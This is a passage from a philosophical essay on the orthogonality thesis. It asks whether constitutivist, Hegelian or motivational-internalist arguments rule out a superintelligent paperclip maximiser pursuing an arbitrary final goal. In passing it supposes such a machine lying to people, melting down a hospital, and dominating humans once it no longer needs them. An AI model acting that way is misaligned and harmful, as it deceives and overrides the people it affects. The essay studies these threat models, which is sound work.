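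Another explanation is that people don't know exactly what they want. Häggström suspects that our flexibility is largely a symptom of this confusion. We try out one goal after another until something suits us, and we are easily influenced. He thinks the nearest human equivalent to the paperclip machine's dedication is a drug addict who robs his mother to pay for heroin. If he is right, many apparent changes of goal are like the machine's discovery that "standard" meant plastic.

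Parenthood is harder to explain in this way. Somebody who doesn't particularly like children may decide to have one, expecting to love it for its own sake. Bostrom suggests that such a person may already want to become someone who loves another person that way, or may want the experience of being a parent. That is plausible for people who plan to have children, but others become parents by accident and come to love their children just as much. They have acquired a new final goal without choosing it, and probably without much reasoning.

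Totschnig argues that people sometimes reorient their lives because they have changed their minds about where value comes from. A monk might lose his faith, for example, and leave the monastery. A defender of goal preservation can reply that the monk's final goal was always to live a good life, not to serve God. That may be true. But if the defender can always find some deeper goal that stayed the same, no human life could count as evidence against the theory, and the theory can't be used to predict what people will do.

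Dung suggests that human final goals might be basic biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people don't revise. This account makes our final goals stable, but it leaves out most of what people live for. Dung's better reply is that humans and AI systems are very different, and that in many AI systems the processes that determine final goals may be independent of intelligence and reasoning, even if they aren't in humans.

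Human beings are therefore good evidence against the claim that intelligent agents never give up a final goal, but the possibility version of the orthogonality thesis doesn't make that claim. Intelligent people also revise their goals in opposite directions, since some leave cults and others join them.

At Armstrong's suggestion, Häggström pictures an agent's changing goal as a path through the space of possible goals, and asks where such paths can end. They can end almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is true, but they all end in the same place if every sufficiently intelligent agent must follow a single objective morality. There could also be a moderate number of possible endpoints. Human experience shows that the paths can be long, but gives little sign that they all lead to the same place.

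Human experience is more relevant to the likelihood version. If engineers build machines that have many loosely ranked ends, as people do, the machines may well revise those ends. Their original goals would then be a poor guide to what they eventually pursued.

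## Whether being an agent rules out any goals

A machine that examined its final goal would need some standard to judge it by, and Totschnig doesn't explain where the machine would find one. Constitutivists think every agent already has one, because some norms follow from what it is to be an agent and bind anyone who acts. Negarestani relies on a similar idea when he argues that making a commitment brings a duty to revise it. Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian, takes the idea much further and tries to derive morality from the fact that people act for reasons.

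Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, explains that constitutivists need to establish that norms of rationality and morality follow from the nature of agency, and that being an agent isn't optional in the way that playing chess is. Critics have attacked both claims. Even if both are true, a machine could still have an arbitrary goal if it could plan just as well without being an agent in the constitutivists' sense.

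### Korsgaard's derivation

In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Korsgaard starts from the fact that people can reflect on their impulses. A hungry dog that finds a sandwich eats it, but a hungry woman who finds one in the office fridge can notice that she wants it and ask whether that is a reason to take it. While she is asking, her hunger doesn't settle what she will do, so she needs a reason for taking it or leaving it.

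To decide whether her hunger is a reason, she needs a principle, such as that she may eat when she is hungry if the food is hers. If her employer had given her this principle, she could ask why she should follow it, just as she asked about her hunger. Korsgaard concludes, as Kant did, that she must give herself the principle. It must also be general, because if she dropped it whenever she had a stronger impulse, her strongest impulse would determine what she did and she wouldn't be deciding anything. In Korsgaard's later version, as Leffler (2019) summarises it in *New Shmagency Worries*, people have to unify themselves in order to act, and without universal principles they are "mere heaps".

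People mostly find their principles in what Korsgaard calls practical identities, the descriptions under which they value themselves. A nurse has a reason to stay after her shift when a patient gets worse, and a visitor on the same ward may not. The nurse could resign and stop thinking of herself as a nurse, but she would still need some identity, because without one she would have no reason to do anything. She needs one because she is a reflective being who acts on reasons, which is roughly what Korsgaard means by "humanity". Korsgaard infers that whoever values anything must value her own humanity, since nothing else could matter to her without it.

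The last step extends this to other people. Korsgaard imagines a man tormenting a stranger, and the stranger asks how the man would like it if someone did that to him. The man would resent it as well as dislike it, because he would think his tormentor had a reason to stop. That reason would come from his being human, and the stranger is human too, so Korsgaard thinks the man has to treat the stranger's humanity as a source of reasons for him. A paperclip machine that followed the argument to this point would have to spare the hospital.

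### From one's own agency to other people's

The machine could object before the last step. To make paperclips, it needs its ability to reason, but it can need that ability without valuing it for its own sake, as a carpenter needs his saw. If the machine could melt itself down to make two better paperclip machines, it would.

Most critics, however, reject the step from valuing one's own agency to valuing that of others. In *Which Moral Requirements Does Constitutivism Support?*, Davis (2016) describes this step as long controversial. Suppose two mothers each care about their own child more than anything else. Consistency requires each to admit that the other has the same reason to protect her own child, but it doesn't require either to love the other's child. Similarly, an agent could value its own agency, admit that other agents have reason to value theirs, and still ignore those agents.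 Korsgaard would reply that reasons are public, so the stranger's pain gives both the stranger and the tormentor a reason. But a tormentor who cared about nobody else could treat the stranger's question as information about the stranger, and Korsgaard needs to show what mistake he would be making.

Even a successful argument from consistency might give the wrong kind of duty, one that concerns other people but isn't owed to them. Suppose a man promises himself that he will smile at strangers. If he scowls at a stranger, he breaks his promise, but he hadn't promised the stranger anything. Samuel (2023), in *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism*, notes that Korsgaard makes a similar criticism of attempts to build morality out of self-interest. Samuel suspects that Korsgaard's own theory has the same fault, since it traces everyone's authority over an agent back to the agent's relation to itself.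 People living near a powerful machine would no doubt welcome either kind of duty, but a duty that rests on the machine's regard for itself won't help them if the machine regards itself as a tool.

Michael Smith, whose argument Davis sets out, tries to derive duties to other agents from fewer assumptions. Smith starts from the common view that an action is a movement that a belief and a desire produce together in the right way. He says "agent" is like "toaster" or "burglar", in that anyone who understands the word knows what makes a good one. On his account, a good agent knows the world it lives in and gets what it desires for its own sake. These abilities can conflict, for example if an agent wants to believe that its team won, whatever the evidence, and can satisfy this desire only by damaging its knowledge. Smith argues that an ideal agent would also have a stronger desire not to interfere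 with its own thinking, because its mind would then be more coherent. It would want the same for its future self. Since it also relies on other agents not to interfere with it, he thinks it would be arbitrary for it to care about its own rational capacities and not about theirs. He concludes that agents have a duty not to interfere with other agents' use of their rational capacities and a duty to help them have such capacities.

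Smith's argument wouldn't rule out wanting paperclips, because he allows that ideal agents can have many different final desires. It would rule out an ideal agent making paperclips at other agents' expense. But an agent's distinction between itself and others may not be arbitrary. A paperclip-making machine uses its own thinking in everything it does, whereas it mostly needs other agents to keep out of its way. So it has reason to want them to respect its capacities, but no obvious reason to respect theirs.

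Smith's duties also describe the ideal agent, and most agents fall short of that ideal. A toaster that burns the bread is a bad toaster, but still a toaster. A machine without Smith's desires would still be an agent, and it might be much better at achieving its goals than any human is.

### Goals that consistency leaves standing

Allan Gibbard imagined an ideally coherent Caligula, an emperor whose overriding aim is to make other people suffer. He has no false beliefs that would explain this aim and no other values that conflict with it. When he asks whether an impulse to torture someone is a reason to act, he finds that by his principles it is. The real Caligula presumably also wanted to be admired and to stay alive, and his own guards murdered him, so he had reasons to behave better. Gibbard's Caligula has arranged his life so that he can be cruel without losing anything he cares about.

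Korsgaard would say that Caligula must value his victims' humanity because he values his own. If that step fails, there is nothing else in his mind to appeal to. Sharon Street accepts this. She is also a constructivist, but she thinks that an agent's reasons depend on the values it happens to start with, and that consistency can only organise those values. A perfectly coherent Caligula would therefore have good reason to torture people, though Street emphasises how different he would be from any human we know. Parfit's man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays is a milder case of the same kind.

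A paperclip maximiser could be as coherent as Caligula. It can be consistent, open to evidence and truthful in its own reasoning without any of this conflicting with its goal, although it may lie to everyone else.

Under a standard norm of rationality, which Leffler (2024) uses as an example in *Rationality, Shmationality*, a person is irrational if she intends to do something, believes that she must do something else to achieve it, and doesn't intend to do that other thing. Suppose the machine intends to build a factory, believes it needs steel, and doesn't intend to get any. It could satisfy the norm by planning to get steel, giving up the factory, or discovering that it was wrong about needing steel. The norm forbids only the combination, so it can't show that the factory was a bad idea.

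Norms of this kind do exclude some goals:

| Final goal | Do formal norms exclude it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| To make a number of paperclips that is both odd and even | Yes | Nothing could count as achieving it. |
| Never to pursue any goal | Yes | An agent that pursues it has already failed. |
| To believe that there are a million paperclips, whatever the evidence | Yes, if agents must be open to evidence | The agent would have to ignore its own count. |
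| To have as much pleasure as possible | No | If chasing pleasure spoils it, the agent can chase something else. |
| To make others suffer as much as possible | No | Caligula's beliefs and plans are all consistent. |
| To make as many paperclips as possible | No | Good reasoning makes the agent better at it. |

Pleasure shows that a goal can be coherent even if it is hard to pursue directly. In *The Shmagency Question*, Silverstein (2015) makes the related point that if agency itself aimed at pleasure, its norm might sometimes require agents to stop deliberating, because paying too much attention to pleasure gets in the way of feeling it.

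Kant's test of universal law would rule out some ways of making paperclips, but not the goal itself. A person has to ask whether she could will that everyone acted on her principle. Somebody who borrows money on a false promise to repay it fails, because nobody would lend if everyone did this. The paperclip machine would fail in the same way if it bought steel on credit and meant never to pay, but it could pay for its steel instead. If its principle were to turn whatever it can reach into paperclips, it could will that everyone did the same, even if somebody then turned the machine itself into paperclips, as long as there were more paperclips in the end.

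Some constitutivists derive norms from a more modest aim than Korsgaard's. David Velleman, for example, thinks that all action aims at being intelligible to the agent. Such theories are easier to believe, but they rule out even fewer goals. The paperclip machine meets Velleman's standard because it can explain everything it does as a way of making paperclips.

### Whether the strong need recognition

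Followers of Hegel think the problem comes from Korsgaard's picture of an agent who reflects alone and only later discovers other people. Samuel argues that nobody can be an agent alone, because agency consists partly in mutual recognition. If this is right, an agent needs no further argument to get from itself to others.

To recognise something, in Samuel's sense, is to treat it as having a certain status. A worshipper may recognise an object as holy by handling it carefully, without thinking the word "holy". She can also recognise another person as able to tell what is holy. If she then sees him handle an unfamiliar cup with great care, she will suspect that the cup is holy and that she failed to notice. She may eventually decide he is wrong, but she can't simply disregard him. Samuel follows Hegel and Fichte in holding that people become able to question their own impulses only through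 disagreement with others whose judgment they take seriously. A faulty instrument wouldn't have this effect, because its user would just recalibrate it.

The recognition must also be mutual. Samuel imagines seeing a friend across a park while the friend, who seems to be looking into a restaurant, sees Samuel reflected in its window. Each recognises the other, but neither knows that the other has done so. Two friends who watch a sunset together, by contrast, each experience it as something they are sharing. Samuel thinks agency depends on relations like the one between these two friends. Brandom's account of commitment is similar, because he thinks people can be answerable for a claim only if others treat them as answerable.

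It is less clear that a powerful agent would need recognition from the weak. In Hegel's story of a master and a bondsman, the master forces the bondsman to acknowledge him, but the acknowledgment is worth little because he doesn't respect the bondsman. The story explains why domination is a poor way to win respect, but it doesn't show that the master will be bad at anything else. Slave-owners ran large estates and planned harvests years ahead, and when they wanted respect, they got it from other slave-owners. A machine that didn't want respect wouldn't be disappointed in the way the master is.

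A Hegelian can reply that recognition is a condition of being an agent, not something agents compete for. But recognition from a few equals would then be enough, so several superintelligent machines might recognise one another and treat human beings much as the slave-owners treated their slaves. A machine might also need human recognition only at first. Samuel points out that society has shaped even a hermit, because he understands himself through ideas he learned from others. But he keeps those ideas when he stops listening to anyone. A machine that learned to reflect among human beings might likewise keep that ability after it no longer had any use for them.

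For Samuel, mutual recognition gets its content from particular forms of social life. He doesn't claim that it fixes what agents must do by itself. For example, a man who wanders into a courtroom, reaches the witness stand and describes what he saw hasn't given testimony, because nobody there has recognised him as a witness. The judge, the lawyers and the witnesses have definite duties, but those duties come from the institution and its history. Samuel thinks that being a person among other persons is likewise a status that came from a long and unfinished process in which separate communities joined together, and not a logical consequence of agency.

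This theory is more believable than Korsgaard's but much less useful for ruling out arbitrary goals. If norms come from a form of life, a society of machines that recognised one another as makers of paperclips would have norms too, and those norms might require more paperclips. Samuel admits that the theory's apparent conservatism will make people who find their own society oppressive uncomfortable, and human beings would have the same complaint about a society of paperclip makers.

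### Why be an agent?

Suppose, though, that agency does bring norms against turning people into paperclips. David Enoch has argued that someone could still be indifferent to them. Ferrero quotes the reply of Enoch's imaginary sceptic: "I am perfectly happy being a shmagent". A shmagent is very like an agent but lacks the aim that constitutivists consider essential to agency. It performs "shmactions" rather than actions, so the norms of action don't apply to it.

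Enoch's objection relies on comparing agency to a game. In Silverstein's example, a chess player's best move is to advance her rook, but the building is about to collapse, so she should leave. The rules of chess bind her only if she has a reason to play, and that reason can't come from the rules. If agency works the same way, its norms bind only those who have a reason to be agents, and constitutivists can't derive that reason from agency itself.

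Ferrero answers that agency differs from chess in two ways. Every other activity falls under agency, so a woman who gives up chess for football is still acting. And anyone who asks whether there is a reason to be an agent is already weighing reasons, which is what agents do. A person can stop being an agent, for instance by taking a sleeping pill, but she has to reason by the standards of agency while deciding whether to take it. A shmagent who argued with Korsgaard would therefore be an agent after all. Ferrero accepts that there can be beings who are completely indifferent to agency, but they can't take part in the argument. Such beings might be very dangerous to others, even though their existence is no objection to constitutivism.

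According to Leffler's 2019 paper, Enoch replied that "You inescapably do this" doesn't imply "You should do this" any more than "You actually do this" does. He also said that the sceptic stands for a problem in the theory and needn't be a real person, so showing that a sceptic refutes himself by speaking doesn't solve the problem. Leffler thinks Ferrero can accept the first point, since the inescapability of agency is only meant to block a question asked from outside agency. Constitutivists can then look elsewhere to explain why the norms have authority.

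Silverstein defends constitutivism by connecting reasons to reasoning. He argues that a being that can't act on the basis of reasoning has no reasons to do anything, so there is no question about whether it should become an agent. An agent can sensibly ask whether she should take a nap, have a third martini or throw herself on a grenade, and agency's own norm can settle the question. The defense doesn't require agency to be inescapable, and Silverstein thinks it isn't, since people escape it every night when they sleep. They may have to act in order to stop acting, but someone also has to do something in his office in order to leave it, and he can still leave. Enoch's word "shmaction" doesn't give non-agents reasons, just as calling what rocks do "ractions" wouldn't give rocks reasons.

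Hille Paakkunainen's simpler defence is that constitutivists don't need there to be a reason to be an agent. A tomato is red because of how its skin reflects light, and this explanation doesn't require anything else to be red. Facts about agency might similarly explain why agents have the reasons they have, even if there is no reason to be an agent. This seems to me the right answer to Enoch's demand, but constitutivists still have to explain how facts about agency give rise to reasons.

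### Shmagents who can plan

Evan Tiffany's criticism bears more directly on machines. Leffler reports that Tiffany agrees with Ferrero that people can't argue their way out of agency, but accuses constitutivists of using "agency" in two senses. The agency that nobody can argue their way out of is minimal, and may be little more than the ability to act for reasons. Korsgaard derives morality from a much richer kind of agency, which includes a commitment to the categorical imperative, Kant's supreme principle of morality. Leffler thinks Tiffany's objection begs the question against Korsgaard, who holds that the rich kind is the only relevant kind of agency.

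Leffler therefore grants Korsgaard the definition and imagines some Martians who don't meet it. Beliefs and desires produce everything they do, and the categorical imperative plays no part in their psychology. But they are intelligent and well informed, they weigh the facts that favour each course of action, and they can explain their behaviour. By Korsgaard's standards they are shmagents. Leffler argues that they nevertheless seem to have reasons, and that a theory that can't explain their reasons is probably wrong about ours.

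Silverstein's paper, which came out earlier, contains a possible reply. If some feature makes agency what it is, a being without that feature wouldn't be much like an agent, just as a game without the board, pieces or rules of chess wouldn't be much like chess. Silverstein thinks a shmagent would at best resemble what Harry Frankfurt called a wanton, a creature that has desires but doesn't care which of them it acts on. Silverstein compares a wanton to an animal and says it couldn't act intentionally.

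But Frankfurt allowed that a wanton might reason very well about how to get what it wants. It just doesn't care whether its desires are worth having. This describes the paperclip machine fairly well. Silverstein may be right that such a creature has no reasons, strictly speaking, and that its behaviour doesn't count as action, but it could still do what its goal requires, such as building a factory.

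Leffler's case also has a weakness, because it stipulates that the Martians are clever. If planning well required a commitment to the categorical imperative, clever Martians would be impossible, and so would the paperclip machine. Constitutivists would then have an argument against the possibility version of the orthogonality thesis. But they would have to show that this commitment contributes something to planning that nothing else could.

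Korsgaard's remarks about unity are the most promising place to look. A being that followed whichever impulse was strongest at the moment could hardly complete a ten-year project, so great capability does seem to require some kind of unity over time. But the paperclip machine has the same goal every day and fits all its plans together to achieve it, which makes it more unified than most human beings. A Kantian could object that an obsession holds the machine together, whereas a full agent would hold itself together by principles it had chosen. That may be an important difference, but it is hard to see how it would make the machine worse at planning.

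Even if Tiffany's distinction is unfair to Korsgaard, it leaves constitutivists with a choice. They can define agency by features that any capable planner must have, such as consistency over time and responsiveness to evidence. The paperclip machine would then be an agent, but the norms that follow wouldn't rule out its goal. Or they can include respect for other agents in the definition. What the machine does would violate the resulting norms, but it would not be an agent, and the definition wouldn't prevent anyone from building it.

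Leffler's 2024 paper suggests that even a definition of agency in terms of formal norms may not mark a limit on capability. For example, a being might take the necessary means to its ends at all times except two o'clock on Tuesday mornings. If agency requires following the norm about means and ends, this being isn't an agent, because it follows a slightly different norm, but it would be very hard to tell apart from one. A paperclip machine built like this would lose a little production each week, assuming nothing important happened at that time.

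Leffler doubts that agency is always more valuable than its close alternatives, which is a problem for anyone who defends the proper norm by appealing to the value of agency. Suppose a murderer comes to the door every Tuesday to ask whether a friend is at home, and suppose the categorical imperative forbids lying to him, as Kant is usually taken to have thought. Someone committed to the imperative on every day except Tuesday would do better by her friend than a true agent would.

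We can also go wrong if we decide what agency requires by looking at the agents we know. *Disability and Nature-First Constitutivism* (Paakkunainen 2026) argues that common assumptions about disability can distort people's judgments of what capacities for agency are like, and can hide the possibility that some disabled ways of being an agent are compatible with excellence. This argument is about human beings, but it lends some support to Le's suspicion that the neorationalists' conditions for having a mind are idealisations of ourselves.

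If a shmagent can plan and act as effectively as an agent, the norms of agency don't undermine the possibility version of the orthogonality thesis, though they might still matter to the likelihood version. Perhaps the easiest way to build a very capable machine is to give it a reflective psychology like ours, in which it asks whether its impulses are reasons and cares about the answer. Such machines might rarely devote themselves to making paperclips. But we would have to learn that from engineering, because analysing the concept of an agent can't show it.

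## Whether recognising a norm moves an agent to follow it

A machine with a reflective psychology might ask whether it ought to keep making paperclips, decide that it ought not to, and keep making them anyway. Whether this could happen depends on how judging that one ought to do something relates to being motivated to do it. Philosophers have studied that relation mainly for moral judgments.

In *Kant's Analysis of Obligation*, Korsgaard explains that for motivational internalists, the reason why an action is right is also a reason for doing it, so anyone who accepts that it is right must have a motive to do it. Externalists think that someone could understand that an action is right, and why, and still have no motive to do it. On their view, people who act on their moral judgments do so because they also have a suitable desire, such as a desire to treat others fairly.

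### Three people who don't do what they think they ought to

Internalism comes in several strengths. According to strong internalism, anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something necessarily has some motivation to do it. According to conditional internalism, this holds only if she meets a further condition. *Recent Work on Motivational Internalism* (Björklund, Björnsson and colleagues, 2011) discusses three popular candidates for the condition: that she is psychologically normal, practically rational, or morally perceptive. According to defeasible internalism, a moral judgment motivates unless something defeats the motivation, and defenders of the view don't have to list every possible defeater in advance.

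Three characters help tell these views apart. An amoralist seems to make moral judgments as competently and sincerely as anyone else, but is completely indifferent to them. A weak-willed smoker thinks he owes it to his children to stop, but lights another cigarette. A depressed woman thinks she ought to ring a friend who is in trouble, but feels no inclination to do anything.

| View | Amoralist | Weak-willed smoker | Depressed woman |
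|---|---|---|---|
| Strong internalism | Impossible. She can't be making a sincere moral judgment. | Possible, if he has some motivation to stop. | Possible only if she has some motivation to ring. |
| Conditional internalism | Possible only if she fails the condition, for example by being irrational. | Possible. | Possible, because depression can make her fail the condition. |
| Defeasible internalism | Possible only if something defeats her motivation. | Possible. | Possible, because depression can defeat her motivation. |
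| Externalism | Possible. She just lacks the relevant desire. | Possible. | Possible. |

The smoker example poses little difficulty for any view, since the smoker presumably wants to stop but wants the cigarette more. Depression is a more serious problem, and it has persuaded many internalists to give up the strong version of their view. However, Michael Cholbi argues that real depressed people don't lack moral motivation in the way the example assumes. Philosophers also disagree about the labels. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006), Russ Shafer-Landau thinks moral beliefs can motivate by themselves, but exhaustion or depression can stop them from doing so, and he calls this view externalism. Michael Smith allows for much the same failures but calls himself an internalist.

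Most of the argument is about the amoralist. Strong internalists say she must be insincere or not really have moral concepts. R. M. Hare suggested that such people use moral words in an "inverted commas" sense. A criminal who hopes for a lighter sentence may tell the judge he knows his act was "wrong", meaning only that other people call it wrong.

This explanation doesn't fit every case. Suppose a woman has spent twenty years working for the sick and the poor because she thought she ought to. She then decides she has done enough and loses her motivation, but still thinks she ought to carry on. She isn't depressed, and she surely knows what "ought" means, since she acted on it for twenty years. Some internalists respond with deferred internalism, the view that a person can make a moral judgment without being motivated if suitably related judgments do come with motivation. These might be her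 own earlier judgments or, in some versions, those of other people in her community.

The communal version would not protect us from a paperclip machine. If the machine had learned its moral vocabulary from people and counted as a member of their community, it could sincerely judge that it ought to spare the hospital and have no motivation to do so. Its judgment would still be a moral one because the people in the community were motivated by theirs.

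### Evidence from patients and psychopaths

Adina Roskies argues that strong internalism is false because there are real amoralists. Her examples are patients with damage to the ventromedial cortex, at the front of the brain. They score normally on tests of intelligence and moral reasoning but often fail to act accordingly. Their skin's electrical conductance also doesn't change as it usually would when they see something emotionally charged, and Roskies takes this to show that they aren't motivated.

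Her critics reply that the patients may not have moral beliefs, or may be motivated after all. The skin response is weak evidence, because people can do their duty calmly. Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine similarly argue that psychopaths' moral judgments are too erratic to show a real grasp of moral concepts. When Shaun Nichols asked ordinary people, most said that psychopaths could understand moral requirements without being motivated by them. That result may show little beyond how people use the word "understand".

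The dispute over orthogonality depends less on whether the patients make genuine moral judgments than on whether people can reason well about what to do and yet be unmoved by the answer. The patients' cases suggest that they can. But people with this kind of damage often manage their money and careers badly too, so they are poor models of a superb planner. An inhumanist could take this as a sign that, at least in humans, whatever makes moral judgments motivating also helps people manage the rest of their lives.

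Smith argues for internalism from an ordinary change of mind. Suppose Jones thinks abortion is wrong and joins protests outside a clinic, and then Thomson persuades her that it is permissible. We would expect Jones to stop protesting. Internalism explains why her motivation follows her judgment. Smith thinks externalists can explain it only by giving Jones a general desire to do whatever is right. But he objects that good people care directly about justice or their families, not just about doing whatever is right. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir answers that a good person can have both kinds of concern. When she judges that someone needs help, her desire to be moral may first lead her to want to help, and that wish can then last by itself.

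If Svavarsdóttir is right, moral judgments move people so reliably because most people already want to be moral. David Brink similarly suggests that the connection between moral judgment and motivation may depend on something deep in human nature, such as sympathy. A machine's designers might not have given it that desire or anything like sympathy.

### A superintelligence that couldn't help being moral

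Internalism still seems to offer a way of refuting the orthogonality thesis. Moral realism is one of four challenges to the usual theory of AI goals that Häggström (2019), in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, considers. The argument, in the form Dung gives it, has three premises:

1. There are objective moral truths.
2. They are knowable, so a superintelligence would know them.
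3. Necessarily, anyone who judges that she morally ought to do something is motivated to do it.

It seems to follow that a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally. Häggström later called a combination of this kind the Moral Realism Tall Order. He remarked on how benign the universe would be if it were true, since the laws of nature would guarantee that any sufficiently intelligent arrangement of matter tried to make things objectively better.

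Häggström's version of the third premise is stronger than Dung's because it requires that an agent who knows the true morality acts on it. Internalists claim only that such an agent has some motivation to do so. J. L. Mackie attributed the stronger view to Plato, who supposedly trusted philosopher-kings with unlimited power because knowledge of the good would overrule all their other inclinations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contemporary philosophers uniformly reject this view. Without it, Bostrom's first fallback position, that a stronger desire could outweigh the moral motivation, is still available.

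The three premises are also hard to reconcile. If moral judgments necessarily motivate and, as the Humean theory holds, beliefs alone never do, then moral judgments aren't beliefs. Many philosophers have concluded that moral judgments express attitudes, somewhat as cheering does. If so, there may be no moral truths for a superintelligence to discover, or at least none as robust as the first premise requires. Anyone who accepts all three premises therefore has to reject the Humean theory or show that it is compatible with them.

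The latest large poll of philosophers' opinions on these questions dates from 2020. Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions. Dung reports the results for specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is:

| Question | Accept or lean towards | Share of metaethicists |
|---|---|---|
| Moral realism or anti-realism? | Realism | 65.35% |
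| | Anti-realism | 25.88% |
| | Other | 11.40% |
| Internalism or externalism? | Internalism | 41.18% |
| | Externalism | 44.80% |
| | Other | 16.74% |

Dung calls the premises reasonably popular, and each is, but the combination may not be. On these figures, the share of metaethicists who accept both realism and internalism could be anywhere from about 7% to 41%. The share would be about 27% if the two opinions were independent, but Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, which would make it lower.

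Philosophers in general are almost equally divided. In PhilPapers' *Moral motivation*, 41% of the 1,429 who answered favoured internalism and 39% externalism. If people who skipped the question or didn't know enough to answer it are also counted, support for internalism fell from 35% in the 2009 survey to 30%, while support for externalism rose from 30% to 33%.

Even if the Tall Order were true, people might not be safe. Bostrom considered the possibility that the true morality requires maximising pleasure. A machine that acted on it would turn matter into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently, and human brains are not very efficient at this. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which the machine would convert almost all of the accessible universe but leave us the Milky Way. But we could arrange this only if we could choose the machine's values, and we couldn't if its knowledge of morality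 determined them.

### What a definition can't do

Dung grants all three premises in his main objection to the argument. He holds that internalism is a claim about when we can correctly say that someone is making a moral judgment, rather than a prediction of what a judgment will cause. For example, a professor of moral philosophy might write excellent papers and give her friends good advice, but never feel any inclination to do what she says people ought to do. Strong internalists usually allow that she could exist, but deny that she genuinely judges that she ought to do these things.

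If a superintelligence says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips without hesitating, strong internalism likewise implies that it didn't sincerely judge killing to be wrong. Dung writes that this is "not comforting."

Björklund and colleagues illustrate this with an analogy from Jon Tresan. A planet necessarily orbits a star because the concept of a planet excludes anything that doesn't, not because planets have a nature that forces them to stay in orbit. The definition doesn't hold the Earth in place. If the Earth drifted away from the sun, it would have the same mass as before but would no longer be a planet in this sense.

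Not every internalist thinks of moral judgment this way. Jonathan Dancy, for example, thinks moral beliefs are a special kind of state that can motivate by itself, and John McDowell thinks a virtuous person's motivation comes from how she sees a situation. On McDowell's view, someone who isn't moved has failed to see something, so an unmoved machine would be missing something cognitive. A superintelligence isn't supposed to have gaps of that kind. Dung says the amoralist's failure to make genuine judgments has nothing to do with intelligence, but this is less obvious if she fails because she doesn't fully understand moral words.

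The important question is then whether the gap would make the machine worse at anything else. If the machine could write the best papers in ethics and predict every moral judgment people make, the gap would not be a handicap, whether or not we called it cognitive. But McDowell argued that an outsider who didn't share a community's concerns might be unable to work out how its members would apply a moral word to new cases. If he is right, a machine that didn't care about cruelty might learn every past use of "cruel" and still misjudge the next one. This would be the kind of connection between goals and abilities that the orthogonality thesis denies. McDowell's claim is about what can be learned without caring, so one can test it by seeing how well machines predict such judgments.

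### Seeing that a goal isn't worth having

Many realists think the question shouldn't depend so much on the meaning of "moral judgment". A machine that could take over the world would have to know calculus, and it would know that no bachelor is married. Nobody discovers such truths by observation alone. If the machine can reach them by reasoning, these realists argue, it should also be able to see that happiness is worth pursuing and that paperclips aren't. They add that a good reasoner who sees that a goal isn't worth having will give it up.

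Dung mentions historical evidence that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has offered for this view. Very few of the great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis, although Werner Heisenberg may have been an exception, and most of the outstanding researchers left Germany and Austria. But many of those who left were Jewish scientists whom the Nazis had dismissed from their posts, so their departure is poor evidence that intelligence produces moral insight.

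The comparison with mathematics is more persuasive, but a mistake in calculus will leave the machine with contradictory proofs or bridges that fall down, whereas a mistaken final goal needn't cause any such trouble. Gibbard's Caligula has no contradictions to discover, and neither does a machine that finds paperclips intrinsically worthwhile. More reasoning would make the machine's opinions more coherent, but it would bring them closer to the truth only if they were roughly right to begin with. A realist can answer that reasoning does more than remove contradictions, and that people sometimes just see that something is pointless. That may be so, but the realist then needs an argument that every sufficiently intelligent mind would see the same things.

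Even if the machine recognised these norms, it might not follow them. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) argues that knowing what one ought to do isn't enough to settle what to do, because for any kind of *ought* there is a rival *ought* that requires something different. Suppose one "clip-ought" to do whatever produces the most paperclips. The machine can know that it ought to spare the hospital and that it clip-ought to melt it down, and still have to decide which to do. A realist will say that the real *ought* has authority and the other is made up. The machine could agree that it ought to follow the real one, but point out that it clip-ought to follow the other.

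### How reasoning could produce a motive

Realists who think that seeing the truth is enough to move an agent have to explain how reasoning can create a new motive. According to Korsgaard's *How We Can Be Free* (2024), Kant accepted that the categorical imperative is a principle of practical reason but wondered how pure practical reason could motivate us.

Thomas Nagel argued in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that recognising a reason can move someone to act without an earlier desire. Some desires, such as hunger, just come over people, while others result from thinking. A woman of thirty who pays into a pension wants to do so, in the sense that she does it intentionally, but she may want to only because she sees that she will need the money at seventy. Seeing that need then explains both her desire and her payment. Nagel thinks that her future need gives her a reason now because her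 future is as real as her present, and that other people's needs give her reasons because they are as real as she is.

A Humean can reply that there may be an earlier desire after all, such as a general concern for her own future or a wish to think things through. Nagel's argument also seems to need more than knowledge. Parfit's man knows that he will be the one in pain on Tuesday, and a paperclip machine could know that the patients in the hospital are real. Nagel would say that neither has fully taken in what these facts mean, but he would then have to show that they were missing a fact and not just a concern.

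Smith accepts the Humean theory that every action requires a desire. He defends it by arguing that beliefs and desires have different directions of fit. A belief is supposed to fit the world, so someone who believes it is dry outside should stop believing it when she sees rain. A desire is for the world to be a certain way, so someone who wants it to be dry can keep wanting this while it rains. A single state with both directions of fit towards the same proposition would apparently be incoherent. Margaret Little has suggested that one state could have both if it were directed at two different propositions, for example by being both a belief that suffering ought to stop and a desire that it stop.

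Smith doesn't need a state of that kind, because he thinks a belief can rationally require a desire. On his theory, to believe that you have a reason to do something is to believe that you would want yourself to do it if you were fully rational. Suppose a man at a party believes that if he were thinking clearly, he would want himself to hand over his car keys. If he has no desire to hand them over, his desires don't match his belief about what it would be rational to want. A rational person will tend to acquire the missing desire, without needing an earlier desire to start from.

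This is a good account of how someone might reason her way to a new motive. It would work on the paperclip machine only if the machine believed that a fully rational version of itself would want something other than paperclips. Smith expects fully rational agents to agree about what to want. If they don't, the machine's fully rational self might want it to pursue paperclips even more efficiently, and the machine could satisfy Smith's requirement without changing its goal.

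Hume and Bernard Williams had argued that pure practical reason can't be the foundation of morality because it can't motivate. Korsgaard (1986), in *Skepticism about practical reason*, replies that such arguments already assume that pure practical reason can't establish what we should do. If it could, a rational agent could be moved by its conclusions.

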